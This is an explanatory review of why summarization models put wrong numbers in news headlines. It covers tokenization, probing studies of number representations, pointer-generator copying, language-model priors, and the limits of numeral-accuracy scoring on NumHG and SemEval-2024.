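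## Does the encoder lose the number, or does the decoder pick the wrong one?

Suppose an article reports 19 deaths in an attack and 55 bodies in a mine, and a headline says that the attack killed 55. The encoder may have failed to record which number belongs to the attack, so the decoder lacked the information to choose correctly. Or the encoder's vectors may have linked 19 to the attack, but the decoder still gave "55" the higher probability. Both failures produce the same headline, so researchers have to examine the model's vectors or change its input to tell them apart.

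### How tokenizers split numbers

The tokenizer could make a number harder to use by splitting it before it reaches the encoder. Byte pair encoding can split similar numbers differently. For example, if a vocabulary contains "598" but not "599", 5981 may become "598" and "1" while 5991 becomes "59" and "91". *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the way models split numbers as a persistent bottleneck.

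Many newer models split numbers by a fixed rule instead. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early versions of Meta's Llama use one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. The table shows how both rules split numbers from earlier examples, with slashes between tokens.

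| Number | One token per digit | Up to three digits per token, from the left |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3 / 5 | 35 |
| 5981 | 5 / 9 / 8 / 1 | 598 / 1 |
| 5,981 | 5 / , / 9 / 8 / 1 | 5 / , / 981 |
| 34.65 | 3 / 4 / . / 6 / 5 | 34 / . / 65 |

Under the second rule, a comma puts the thousands digit in its own token. Without the comma, the token "598" combines the thousands, hundreds and tens digits. Reddy and colleagues found that some models did arithmetic at least as well with correctly placed commas as without them.

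Splitting also turns copying into several steps. To copy 34.65, a decoder has to write "34", then the decimal point, then "65". It could start with the right price and finish with digits from another, producing a figure that isn't in the article.

Tokenization determines both what the encoder receives and what the decoder has to predict at each step. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated these two effects by training small decoder-only models from scratch to add three-digit numbers, choosing the input and output formats independently.

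| Input | Output | Correct sums, best five versions of each model |
|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 100% |
| digits | whole numbers | 98.9% |
| whole numbers | digits | 98.6% |
| whole numbers | whole numbers | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output format drives performance. The accuracies alone don't show this, since changing either the input or the output from whole numbers to digits closes most of the gap. The training curves are better evidence, because models with the same output format learned similarly whatever their input format.

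The models' internal vectors also depended on the output format. Just before the answer, a simple classifier could recover all three digits of the sum from the vectors of models that wrote whole numbers, but only the next digit from those of models that wrote one digit at a time. So if a summarizer handles numbers better after a change of tokenizer, this doesn't prove that its encoder had been losing them.

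### What number vectors contain

The classifier in that experiment is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from another model's vectors while the other model stays unchanged. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, used probes to check whether a number's vector reflects the number's size. In one test, the probe received the vectors of five numbers of similar size and had to pick the largest. They trained it on 80% of the numbers in a range and tested it on the other 20%, so it could not succeed by memorizing individual numbers.

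| Vectors | Accuracy, numbers up to 99 | Accuracy, numbers up to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16% | 21% |
| BERT (parts of words) | 95% | 52% |
| GloVe (whole words) | 90% | 72% |
| ELMo (built from characters) | 98% | 76% |
| Character-based network trained on this task | 97% | 88% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so BERT's vectors contain a good deal of information about a number's size, but less as the range of numbers grows. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because BERT splits similar numbers in different ways.

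Accuracy can also be low because the probe does not suit the way the model represents numbers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that the vectors for the integers from 0 to 999 follow wave-like patterns, which earlier probes did not account for. A probe designed for them recovered the exact integer almost every time in nearly all the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested. The exception was one of the larger OLMo 2 models, which still made almost no mistakes in addition and subtraction.

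Kadlčík and colleagues also tested whether inaccurate vectors cause errors. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted those four vectors to fit the general pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Inaccurate vectors therefore caused some of the errors, but most remained. Across six models, between 0% and 41% of addition and subtraction errors involved a number the probe misread.

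Accurate vectors for single tokens don't guarantee an accurate vector for a longer text. *MoMaTune* (2026) tested seven models on numerical records and compared changes to the first and fourth decimal digits. Changing the first digit alters the value 1,000 times as much as changing the fourth, but it moved the record's vector only 1.1 to 2.1 times as far. The models could contain the exact digits and still barely distinguish a large change from a tiny one.

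### White's probes of summarizers

These studies tested general language models. White (2022), in *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models*, applied probes to the encoders of eight summarizers, which were versions of Pegasus, T5, BART, DistilBART (a smaller BART) and ProphetNet (another encoder-decoder model). Each had already had its training on XSum or CNN/DailyMail. White left the encoders unchanged and trained small networks to do six tasks with their output:

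- Convert a percentage such as "10.3%" to 0.103.
- Convert basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so that "15 basis points" becomes 0.0015.
- Give the logarithm of an amount such as "15.3 billion".
- Give both ends of a range such as "27.3-65.1".
- Add two numbers.
- Identify the unit in a phrase such as "14.3 hours", out of 173 possible units.

White ran each task with numbers up to 99.9 and again with numbers up to 999.9, for 12 experiments in total. Each used 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples, and White averaged five runs.

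The three baselines were random vectors, BERT with random weights, and pre-trained BERT that had not been trained to summarize. The table gives the average error for some of the models and tasks.

| Vectors | Percentages up to 99.9 | Percentages up to 999.9 | Basis points up to 99.9 | Ranges up to 99.9 | Sums, numbers up to 99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.37 | 146.4 | 1.63 | 2,652 | 3,309 |
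| BERT, random weights | 9.46 | 85.7 | 0.09 | 1,130 | 1,665 |
| BERT, pre-trained | 5.62 | 60.5 | 0.31 | 982 | 1,904 |
| Pegasus, XSum | 9.76 | 94.5 | 0.11 | 1,466 | 2,416 |
| T5, CNN/DailyMail | 11.71 | 147.9 | 0.13 | 1,419 | 2,016 |
| BART, XSum | 5.33 | 79.0 | 0.20 | 1,478 | 2,147 |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 9.42 | 113.2 | 0.30 | 1,489 | 1,745 |
| ProphetNet, CNN/DailyMail | 4.60 | 70.3 | 0.08 | 1,248 | 1,524 |

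No summarizer consistently beat the baselines. Excluding the unit task, there are 80 comparisons with each baseline. The summarizers had a lower average error in 71 of the comparisons with random vectors, but in only 34 of those with pre-trained BERT.

The errors for ranges and sums seem far too large for numbers below 100, so they are useful only for comparing models within a column. Results also varied greatly between runs. BART's average error of 5.33 on percentages has a standard deviation of 5.34. On the unit task with larger numbers, the CNN/DailyMail version of BART averaged 44% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 50 points, which suggests that the probe learned the task in some runs and failed completely in others, which would be a problem with training the probe rather than with the encoder.

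### Does a poor probe score explain wrong numbers?

White concludes that encoders contribute to invented quantities. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A wrong number in a summary comes from the encoder's representation of the input, the decoder's generation of the output, or both.
2. The encoder contributes by representing quantities inadequately.
3. Worse performance on the probing tasks means a larger contribution from the encoder.
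4. The encoders performed poorly compared with the baselines, so they contribute to the problem.

The third step is the weakest. White's tasks mostly test whether a probe can recover a number's size, but copying a number requires only its identity. A decoder can copy "19" without any information about whether 19 is larger than 16, just as it can copy an unfamiliar surname.

For the random baseline, White gave each token in BERT's vocabulary one fixed random vector, so "19" always had one vector and "16" always had another. These vectors contain no information about a number's size, but they identify every token, so a decoder could learn to copy from them. An encoder that scores below this baseline has therefore not necessarily lost anything that copying requires.

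The results for BERT with random weights support the same conclusion. This model had learned nothing about language or quantities, yet it beat the XSum version of BART in nine of the 12 experiments because its layers left enough of the original tokens intact for a probe to use.

A second problem is that White's inputs were bare numbers and short phrases. In a news article, a summarizer has to work out which of a dozen numbers is the death toll, and a probe of "10.3%" alone cannot test that ability. Deng and colleagues similarly argue that tests of text embedding models should put numbers in context, because real applications rarely handle them in isolation.

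White's results are more relevant where a headline needs a new number. A model needs information about size or place value to round 34.65, add 19 and 16, or choose the larger of two tolls. Qian and colleagues found that BART missed the journalist's number in 78.9% of the cases that needed addition and 23.5% of those that needed only copying. Weak representations could help explain the failed additions, but not the failed copies.

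White leaves to further research whether models with poor probe scores write more wrong numbers. The available results don't suggest a simple link. On NumHG, BART matched more numerals than T5 or Pegasus. In White's study, the XSum version of BART did better than T5 and Pegasus on percentages up to 99.9 but worse than both on amounts such as "15.3 billion". These comparisons are rough because the two studies trained the models on different data.

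### Wrong numbers copied from the article

BRIO's headlines offer some evidence that the decoder picks the wrong number. In the error analysis by Huang, Chen and colleagues, about 60% of BRIO's mismatched headlines with exactly one numeral contained a number copied from the article, on both copy and reasoning items. BRIO reproduced these numbers accurately, so its encoder had evidently preserved their tokens well enough to copy.

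The encoder may still contribute to these errors. To choose 19 over 55, the decoder needs vectors that link each number to what it counts, and the encoder helps build those links. If the vector for "19" contains too little about the attack, the decoder may copy the wrong number even though every token is preserved. Some of the 60% were also acceptable choices. Human judges gave BRIO 79.1% of the available points for numeral accuracy, although only 66.56% of its headlines matched the reference numeral.

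Two SemEval items from earlier, the mother of three and the pregnant 66-year-old, show how hard the links can be to make. To fill the blank in "Mother of ___ Gives Huge Gift to Dying Friend", a system has to work out that the mother is the woman giving the gift, not the dying woman. The gift is a home for the dying woman's six children, so the answer is 3, the number of children the giver already had. The most common answer, 6, is an easy mistake because the passage that Chen and colleagues reproduce names all six children and mentions the other three only in passing.

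In the headline "Brit Mum-to-Be 'Younger at Heart' Than ___, She Tells Critics", the missing number has to be the woman's real age, because she says she feels younger than that. All the systems chose 39, which fits the words "younger at heart", but the number after "than" has to be the older age.

A model could represent 3, 6, 39 and 66 perfectly and still make either mistake, by choosing the wrong person's children or the wrong age. At least three of the four systems that gave these answers were decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder. For them, the question is whether the internal vectors correctly link the number to what it describes, and whether the model uses that link when it generates the output.

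How many numbers an article contains may matter more than how long it is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how language models retrieve an item that a text has paired with another, and found that behaviour depended mainly on how many pairs the model had to distinguish. Padding the text made little difference. If this also holds for summaries, an article with the NumHG average of 13.7 numbers would be difficult even if it were short.

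### A decoder that can point

Letting the decoder copy words directly from the source is one way to prevent lost tokens. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes such a system, a pointer-generator network built from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The paper's baseline could output only words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,000. Scores such as "2-0" could fall outside that vocabulary because the system treated each one as a single word.

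At every step, the pointer-generator network combines two sets of probabilities. One covers the words in the vocabulary, as in an ordinary decoder. The other uses the attention weights on the source as probabilities of copying each word. The combined probability of a word w is

P(w) = g · V(w) + (1 − g) · Σ aᵢ

where V(w) is the vocabulary probability, the sum adds the attention weights aᵢ at every position where w occurs in the source, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates afresh at each step. A low g favours copying.

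In an invented case for "Mexico Gunmen Kill", g is 0.2, the attention weight is 0.6 on "19" and 0 on "35", which isn't in the article, and the vocabulary probabilities are 0.1 for "19" and 0.3 for "35". Then P(19) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50, and P(35) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The network writes 19 even though 35 has the higher vocabulary probability. Pointing therefore makes it easier to copy a number exactly but harder to write a sum that isn't in the article.

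See and colleagues show an article in which Andy Murray beats Dominic Thiem 3-6, 6-4, 6-1. The baseline's summary gives the score as 6-3, 6-4, 6-1 and names the wrong opponent. The best pointer-generator network gets both right. They report that pointing almost always copied factual details correctly, but they did not count numerical errors.

The Murray example fits both explanations. The baseline's encoder may have produced nearly the same vector for 3-6 and 6-3. The decoder may also have favoured 6-3 because sports reports normally put the winner's games first, and a winner usually takes the first set. Pointing can correct either problem because it copies the word itself instead of reconstructing it from a vector.

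The network became more reliable partly by writing less of its own text. In tests, g averaged only 0.17, and 35% of the sentences in the network's summaries were whole sentences from the article, compared with 1.3% in the references. Pointing also can't correct a wrong choice of number, so if most of the attention is mistakenly on "55", the network copies 55.

*Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020) describes this design as the leading one from 2017 until Transformer models overtook it on ROUGE. Standard Transformer summarizers such as BART have no separate pointer, but their attention layers can learn to copy. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) divides copying in language models into selecting a position and transferring its content. A pointer transfers the content exactly, so if it copies a wrong number, it selected the wrong position.

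### The language prior

A decoder also has expectations about what usually comes next, whatever the article says. To measure this language prior, Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, compared BART's predictions with and without the article. For each token of a summary, they obtained three sets of probabilities:

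- from the trained summarizer with the full article;
- from the same summarizer with no article, only the summary so far;
- from the original pre-trained BART, also with no article.

They measured the distance between two sets of token probabilities by adding up the absolute differences over all tokens, so the distance ranges from 0 to 2. For example, if a summarizer gives "19" a probability of 0.9 with the article and 0.1 without it, the distance is at least 1.6.

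On XSum, 17.6% of BART's decisions were close to what both versions predicted without seeing the article. Many of these were function words like prepositions, or the obvious end of a name, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Another 69.6% differed clearly from both predictions, so they depended on the article. For 2.1%, only the trained summarizer made nearly the same prediction without the article, which suggests that BART had memorized phrases from XSum's references.

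British news reports often convert foreign sums into pounds, and Xu and Durrett found the sequence "m (£" among the patterns that BART had memorized from XSum. As an example of a hallucinated number, White prints a Pegasus summary stating that Hong Kong regulators fined the Royal Bank of Scotland "$5m (£3.2m)". Once a decoder has written the opening bracket and the pound sign, it has to produce a sum in pounds even if the article doesn't contain one. Training on reference summaries that include details missing from their articles strengthens such habits.

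Xu and Durrett don't report results for numerals separately, so the share of wrong numbers that comes from the prior is unknown. The 69.6% also measures dependence on the article, not accuracy, so "Mexico Gunmen Kill 55" would count toward it even if the number is wrong.

Language models may also have a prior about individual digits. According to Benford's law, the first digit of numbers in many real collections is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar pattern in a large collection of training text. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. Mistral-7B produced too many small digits, and the first wrong digit in its answers was even more likely to be small.

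The bias can also affect copying. When Shao and colleagues asked a Llama model to double the last number in a sequence ending in 1.81 and 8.26, it treated 1.81 as the last number. It did not make this mistake when the last number was 1.05. In another example, a model changed 14100 to 14110 when restating an equation.

Shao and colleagues traced the bias mainly to feed-forward units in the models' later layers, which process each token's vector after the attention step. Switching off the 0.01% of these units that most favoured the digit 1 corrected the copy of 14100. In the main tests, it corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers, depending on the model and task. But it also made some correct answers wrong, and overall accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points. Digit bias therefore explains some errors in these models, but probably only a few. It can't explain the answer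 of 6 for the mother of three, because the right number has the smaller digit. A preference for small digits could explain the answer of 39 instead of 66, but so could the words "younger at heart".

### When the right answer is present but unused

Some experiments show directly that a model can contain the right answer and still give a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small decoder-only models a text that assigned different words to different labels, followed by filler and a question about one label. When the models failed, they usually gave a word that belonged to another label. Karim and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's final-layer vectors from those failures, and it recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

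Karim and colleagues also repeated the correct assignment close to the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The task resembles choosing between 19 and 55, but it used words in artificial texts. News articles seldom label their numbers so clearly.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports a similar gap for numbers. Open models comparing two numbers in different notations were right at most 70% of the time, but probes of their internal vectors picked the larger number more than 93% of the time. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on the task, while the models were given only one worked example. After ordinary training on the same task, the models' own answers were right 92% of the time on average. Much of the gap therefore came from the models' lack of training in using the information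 for this task.

In other cases, the information does seem to be missing. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) probed a small Llama model for the correct result of a calculation, and the probe was clearly more accurate when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. One would expect this if the model had often failed to work out the result at all. Choosing a number from a text and calculating a new one may therefore fail for different reasons.

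The wording around a number can also affect whether a model uses it. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) added a wrong number after the solution to an arithmetic problem. Two small models repeated it in 45% and 26% of cases when it stood alone, but in 77% and 85% when words such as "actually it should be" came before it. A summarizer might also be more likely to copy a number from a prominent sentence, although this study did not test summaries.

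### Experiments that could separate the causes

Each explanation fits some errors better than others.

| Possible cause | Errors it explains well | Errors it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses the size of a number | wrong sums, differences and rounding | exact copies of the wrong number |
| The encoder doesn't link the number to what it counts | 6 for the mother of three | sums in pounds that the article never gives |
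| The decoder ignores a link that is present | 6 for the mother of three | wrong calculations, if the vectors lack the result |
| The decoder follows its language prior | invented conversions, changed digits | rare or surprising numbers copied exactly |

The second and third causes would produce the same headlines, so counting errors can't separate them. An experiment to do so would need headlines in which human judges agree that a summarizer copied the wrong number, along with similar headlines that it got right. A probe would take the encoder's vectors and a description, such as "people killed at the rehabilitation centre", and identify the matching number. If it succeeded on the correct headlines but failed on the wrong ones, the encoder would be the likely cause. If it succeeded on both, that would suggest the decoder was at fault.

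The probe would need a control, because a powerful probe could learn the links itself. Researchers could run the same probe on the token vectors before they enter the encoder. If it did equally well there, its success on the encoder's output would not be evidence that the encoder had captured the links.

A probe also can't show whether the decoder uses what the probe finds. To test this, researchers could change 19 to 23 in a copy of the article, encode both versions, and replace the original's vectors for "19" with the copy's vectors for "23". If a headline changes from 19 to 23, the decoder is reading the number from those vectors. If a headline with 55 stays the same, they could strengthen the link between "19" and the attack in the encoder's output and see whether the decoder switches to 19.

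Repeating "the attack killed 19" in the article, as Karim and colleagues did with their labels, would be simpler but less informative, because an improvement could have two causes. In an encoder-decoder model, the repetition changes the encoder's vectors and also gives the decoder another place to copy from.

The language prior is easier to isolate. Researchers can keep the headline up to the number, remove the article as Xu and Durrett did, and compare the wrong number's probability with and without the article. If "£3.2m" is nearly as probable without the article, the prior is enough to explain the error. If its probability falls sharply, something in the article led the model to that number, and the probe and the exchange of vectors are the relevant tests.

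## Scoring a number by whether it matches the reference

Experiments like these require knowing which headlines contain a wrong number. The easiest way to find out is to compare the number in each generated headline with the one the journalist used, and most NumHG results so far are based on this comparison.

### What numeral accuracy counts

The result is the numeral accuracy that Huang, Chen and colleagues report for their five models:

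numeral accuracy = headlines whose numeral equals the reference numeral / all generated headlines

Headlines without a numeral stay in the denominator, so they count as failures. The calculation doesn't use the article, so a number the article supports can fail and one it doesn't support can pass. These invented headlines for the Mexican article show both cases.

| Headline | Matches the reference (35) | Supported by the article |
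|---|---|---|
| Mexico Gunmen Kill 35 | yes | yes |
| Mexico Gunmen Kill Over 30 | no, less precise | yes |
| 16 Killed in Ciudad Madero | no, different number | yes |
| Mexico Gunmen Kill Dozens | no, no numeral | yes |
| 19 Killed in Chihuahua, 16 in Ciudad Madero | no, two numerals | yes |
| 35 Gunmen Attack Mexican Rehab Center | yes | no |
| Mexico Gunmen Kill 55 | no | no |

A number can be marked wrong even when it is more exact than the reference. Rajpoot and Chukamphaeng (2024), in *Team NP_PROBLEM at SemEval-2024 Task 7*, give an example in which the Dow Jones share index closes up 53.92 points in the article and 54 in the headline. Their training data lists 54 as the right answer and 53.92 as the wrong one.

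Numeral accuracy misjudges four of the five headlines about the man missing from an Australian town. The BART and Pegasus headlines pass because they match the journalist's 11, even though they make a false claim about top suspects. The headlines that Huang, Chen and colleagues print for T5 and Season are true but fail.

The formula also assumes that the reference has exactly one numeral. Bahad and colleagues quote a reference from the SemEval data that has three, "Italian Going 168mph Gets 4 Tickets in 1 Hour". A headline that mentions only the four tickets would be accurate, but whether it counts as a match depends on which numeral the scoring program checks.

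### BRIO's mismatches

In the error analysis of BRIO, about 37% of the mismatched headlines on copy items had no numeral or more than one. This gives a rough idea of how many mismatches may contain nothing false. Huang, Chen and colleagues did not check each number against the article, so the headlines with several numerals may still include errors.

BRIO matched the reference on 70.43% of copy items, so the full breakdown for these items is roughly as follows.

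| BRIO's headline on copy items | Share |
|---|---|
| One numeral, same as the reference | 70.4% |
| One numeral, different from the reference | 18.5% |
| No numeral | 7.0% |
| More than one numeral | 4.1% |

Of the headlines with exactly one numeral, 79% (70.4 / 88.9) match the reference. Counting only these headlines raises the match rate on reasoning items from 60% to 66%. The 18.5% of all headlines whose single numeral differs from the reference are the most likely to contain errors, but some of them give a true number from another part of the story.

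BRIO's published scores are slightly inconsistent with those of the other four models. Each of the other models' overall, copy and reasoning scores imply that 69% of the test items are copy items, while BRIO's imply 63%. If BRIO's copy and reasoning scores are right, its overall score should be about 67% instead of 66.56%, which would still rank fourth of the five.

### What human raters made of the same models

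Huang, Chen and colleagues also had five graduate students in communication and media studies rate the headlines for 100 randomly chosen articles. The students saw each article with the five models' headlines, without knowing which model wrote each one. They gave a headline 2 points if all its numbers were correct, 1 if some were, and 0 if none were. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.85.

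| Model | Numeral accuracy (%) | Human score for numbers (% of points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 70.09 | 59.2 | −10.9 |
| T5 | 67.84 | 53.9 | −13.9 |
| Season | 67.81 | 62.7 | −5.1 |
| BRIO | 66.56 | 79.1 | +12.5 |
| Pegasus | 66.45 | 64.6 | −1.9 |

BART drops from first to fourth and BRIO rises from fourth to first. The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.8. But the raters' scores for numbers have a rank correlation of +0.8 with ROUGE-1, which barely changes when a number is wrong. With only five models, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so neither correlation is strong evidence by itself.

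The differences in the last column are more informative. If both scores covered the same headlines, each difference would equal

credit given to headlines that do not match − credit withheld from headlines that do

Raters must then have given BRIO at least 12.5 points for headlines whose number differed from the journalist's, and denied BART at least 10.9 points for headlines whose number matched. The "top suspects" headline is an example of such a match.

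The automatic score comes from the whole test set, while the other covers only 100 articles. In a random sample of 100, BART's match rate would typically differ from 70% by four or five points. Such variation could explain the small differences between the two scores for Season and Pegasus, but probably not the differences for the other three. An unusually hard sample is not a good explanation either, since BRIO scored above its match rate on the same 100 articles.

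The students may also have marked a model's numbers down because its headlines were clumsy. They rated each headline for readability and suitability too, and BRIO came first on both. The models rank in the same order for readability as for numbers, except that BART and T5 swap places. The scale also doesn't specify what score a headline with no number should get. Still, the students were outside raters who did not know which model they were judging, and BRIO's 20-point lead over BART is too large to be explained by the choice of articles.

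### Nine systems at SemEval-2024

The SemEval-2024 competition repeated the comparison with newer models. It included the fill-in-the-blank task and another in which systems wrote whole headlines. Chen and colleagues scored nine entries automatically, then had the competing teams rate one another's headlines. The teams rated the numbers in 50 headlines per system, and each headline received three ratings.

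| System | Underlying model | Numeral accuracy (%) | ROUGE-1 | Human score for numbers (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP-Problem | Mistral-7B | 73.49 | 39.82 | 1.57 |
| Challenges | BART | 72.96 | 31.22 | 1.70 |
| YNU-HPCC | Flan-T5 | 69.04 | 48.85 | 1.69 |
| Infrrd.ai | Llama 2-7B | 65.84 | 46.79 | 1.81 |
| hinoki | T5 | 62.35 | 43.07 | 1.67 |
| NCL_NLP | Mistral-7B | 62.12 | 43.51 | 1.73 |
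| NoNameTeam | not stated | 55.72 | 40.65 | 1.59 |
| Noot Noot | GPT-3.5 or Mixtral | 38.39 | 31.47 | 1.68 |
| ClusterCore | Llama | 38.23 | 33.47 | 1.60 |

NP-Problem ranked first on numeral accuracy, the automatic measure, but got the lowest human score, while Infrrd.ai ranked fourth on numeral accuracy and got the highest human score. Across all nine systems, the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.12. Without NP-Problem it is 0.60, so a single system accounts for much of the disagreement. Rajpoot and Chukamphaeng, who built NP-Problem, trained it to prefer the journalist's headline over its own whenever the numbers differed. This is close to training on numeral accuracy itself, which could raise the score without making the numbers correct more often.

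However, the human scores are too close together to rank the systems firmly. With 50 headlines per system, the standard error of the 0.24-point gap between first and last could be as large as 0.14 points. The five systems between 1.67 and 1.73 are effectively tied. The more notable result is that, on average, the systems matched the journalist's number 60% of the time but received 84% of the available points, even though a headline with no number received none.

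Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can improve the choice of number but might make headlines less similar to the journalists'. The evidence for this trade-off comes almost entirely from two systems, NP-Problem and Challenges. Among the other seven, numeral accuracy and ROUGE-1 rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

Those two systems may have generated too much text. Their BERTScore recall, which measures how much of the reference has a close counterpart in the generated headline, is similar to that of the other systems, at 48.6 for NP-Problem and 47.6 for Challenges. Their precision, which measures how much of the generated headline has a close counterpart in the reference, is only 27.8 and 19.5. A headline with the right content and a lot of extra text would be expected to score this way, and the extra text would also lower its ROUGE-1.

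Later results also suggest that a system can do well on both measures. When Qian and colleagues retested the NP-Problem and NCL_NLP methods on a cleaned version of the data, NP-Problem's ROUGE-1 was 49.24, more than nine points higher than at SemEval. Their own system, TEN, scored best on both measures, with a ROUGE-1 of 51.14 and a numeral accuracy of 77.20%. NP-Problem also lost its earlier 11-point lead over NCL_NLP in numeral accuracy, scoring 74.57% to NCL_NLP's 74.94%. A gap in numeral accuracy can therefore depend heavily on how a team trains its model and which articles are in the test.

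### Rivals as raters

Having competitors rate each other is inexpensive, but the teams had an interest in the result and did not rate consistently. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that different people rated different headlines for numerical accuracy, so a strict team could lower the scores of whichever systems it judged.

In a second exercise, each team picked the best headline for each of 100 articles, choosing among the journalist's headline and those of the eight other teams. The teams' tastes differed widely. ClusterCore gave 70 of its 100 votes to Noot Noot, while NCL_NLP and YNU-HPCC gave it none. Noot Noot received the most votes, 146, but won or tied on only 11 articles because nearly half of its votes came from one team.

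Popular headlines did not necessarily have their numbers right, either. For a story about the Dow approaching 20,000, the two headlines with the most votes were "Dow Falls 64 Points, Comes Within Half a Point of 20K" and "Dow Stocks Soar but Fail to Reach 20,000 Mark". Chen and colleagues consider all the headlines chosen for this story accurate and praise the first for including the 64-point decline. But the two headlines disagree about whether the Dow rose or fell, so at least one probably misleads readers. If the first one does, the raters voted for a headline that had the correct number but described a rise as a fall.

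### Is the journalist's number the most informative?

Chen and colleagues assume that the journalist's number is nearly always the most informative choice. If that were true, numeral accuracy would still be a good guide to quality.

Their own vote is a rough test. The journalists' headlines received 115 of 899 votes, or 12.8%, compared with the 11.1% expected from picking at random among nine headlines. They won or tied on 28 of the 100 articles. ClusterCore won or tied on 31, although it matched the journalist's number less often than any other system.

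The votes undermine the idea that a good headline needs the same number as the journalist's. They don't show that the journalists chose their numbers badly, because the teams voted on whole headlines, and a journalist's headline with the best number could have lost on its wording.

Teams chose a range of reasonable headlines for a story about a basketball labour dispute. The favourite was "NBA Season Cancellations Likely to Extend Through November 28 Due to Salary". Others mentioned a 50-50 split of revenue, two more weeks without games, or 102 more lost games, and one gave both the two weeks and the 102 games. These numbers are compatible, but if the journalist's headline had just one of them, at least four of the seven headlines that Chen and colleagues print would fail, whichever number it was.

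Chen and colleagues preferred the winning headline because it combined the cause, the consequence and the dates. Comparing single numerals cannot measure how informative that combination is.

A number can fail to match the reference because the summary chose a different topic, even if the number is correct. Qian and colleagues describe an article about a tornado in which the journalist's headline is about the tornado's rank, while the NCL_NLP method focuses on elevation. They treat this as a mistake of topic. An elevation copied correctly from the article would still fail to match, just as an invented rank would.

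### Why GPT-4o scored 21%

GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, has the lowest published scores. Qian and colleagues had it write headlines without training on the task or worked examples. It matched the journalist's number on 21.39% of 3,579 NumHG articles and 6.23% of 1,605 XSum articles whose reference summaries contain a whole number. BART, a much smaller model that was trained on each dataset, reached 71.59% and 29.34%.

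If these scores were error rates, GPT-4o would get the number wrong in 79% of headlines and 94% of XSum summaries. That is hard to believe, since the same model made one numerical error in 100 summaries of Arabic news. Several features of the test probably lower its score even when its numbers aren't false.

Every NumHG reference contains a numeral. BART learned this from thousands of examples. GPT-4o had none, so it scored zero for each good headline it wrote without a number.

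Notation may also affect the score. Noot Noot and ClusterCore, the two SemEval entries that prompted a model without training it on NumHG, matched 57% and 52% of copy items but only 4% and 14% of reasoning items. The other seven systems all matched more than half of the reasoning items. Most reasoning items only require a change of notation, such as writing "three" as 3, the usual style in these headlines. A model that hasn't learned this style might write "Three Children Killed", and a scoring program that looks for digits would find no numeral. This is a guess about how the program works, but it would explain why the two untrained entries did so badly on these items.

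Noot Noot is the closest parallel to the GPT-4o test that also has human ratings. Bahad and colleagues simply told their model to generate a headline based on the article. They say the model was Mixtral, though the competition overview lists it as GPT-3.5. It matched the journalist's number 38% of the time but earned 1.68 out of 2 from human raters. If the rated headlines matched at the same 38% rate, and every match earned full marks, the mismatched headlines must have averaged about 1.5 points. So the raters did not consider most of those mismatches to be false numbers.

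Changing only the prompt can change a model's score. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the topic, the entities, the numbers and its reasoning before the headline, its score rose from 21.39% to 33.01% on NumHG and from 6.23% to 9.91% on XSum, while its ROUGE-1 hardly changed. A large part of the low first score therefore reflects what the model had been asked to do. Some of the gain may also come from better arithmetic, since the new prompt asked for the calculation.

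XSum also poses a problem because, by the rough estimate from token matching, at most 29% of the references with a quantity have the same quantity tokens in the article. A model can match a number missing from the article only by luck or from background knowledge. TEN matched 39% of the numbers in its XSum test. Some of the extra matches will be numbers that the article gives in another form, but others may be unsupported guesses that happened to be right. Such guesses raise numeral accuracy, so a higher score on XSum could even go with less faithful summaries.

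GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, but no NumHG scores for the leading models of 2026 appear to have been published. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, an August 2026 survey, lists newer tests such as NumericBench, Number Cookbook and GSM-Symbolic, but these cover number handling and problem solving, not headline writing. A current model would surely add 19 and 16 correctly more often than BART did. Without examples, though, it would have no better basis for choosing the combined toll the journalist wanted, so its numeral accuracy could still be low.

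### Where matching is a fair test

Matching works best when only one number can be right, as in most of the fill-in-the-blank task. If a system fills the blank in "Mexico Gunmen Kill ___" with 55, it has almost certainly made an error. But 55 could be correct in a headline the system writes itself, since that headline may be about the mine.

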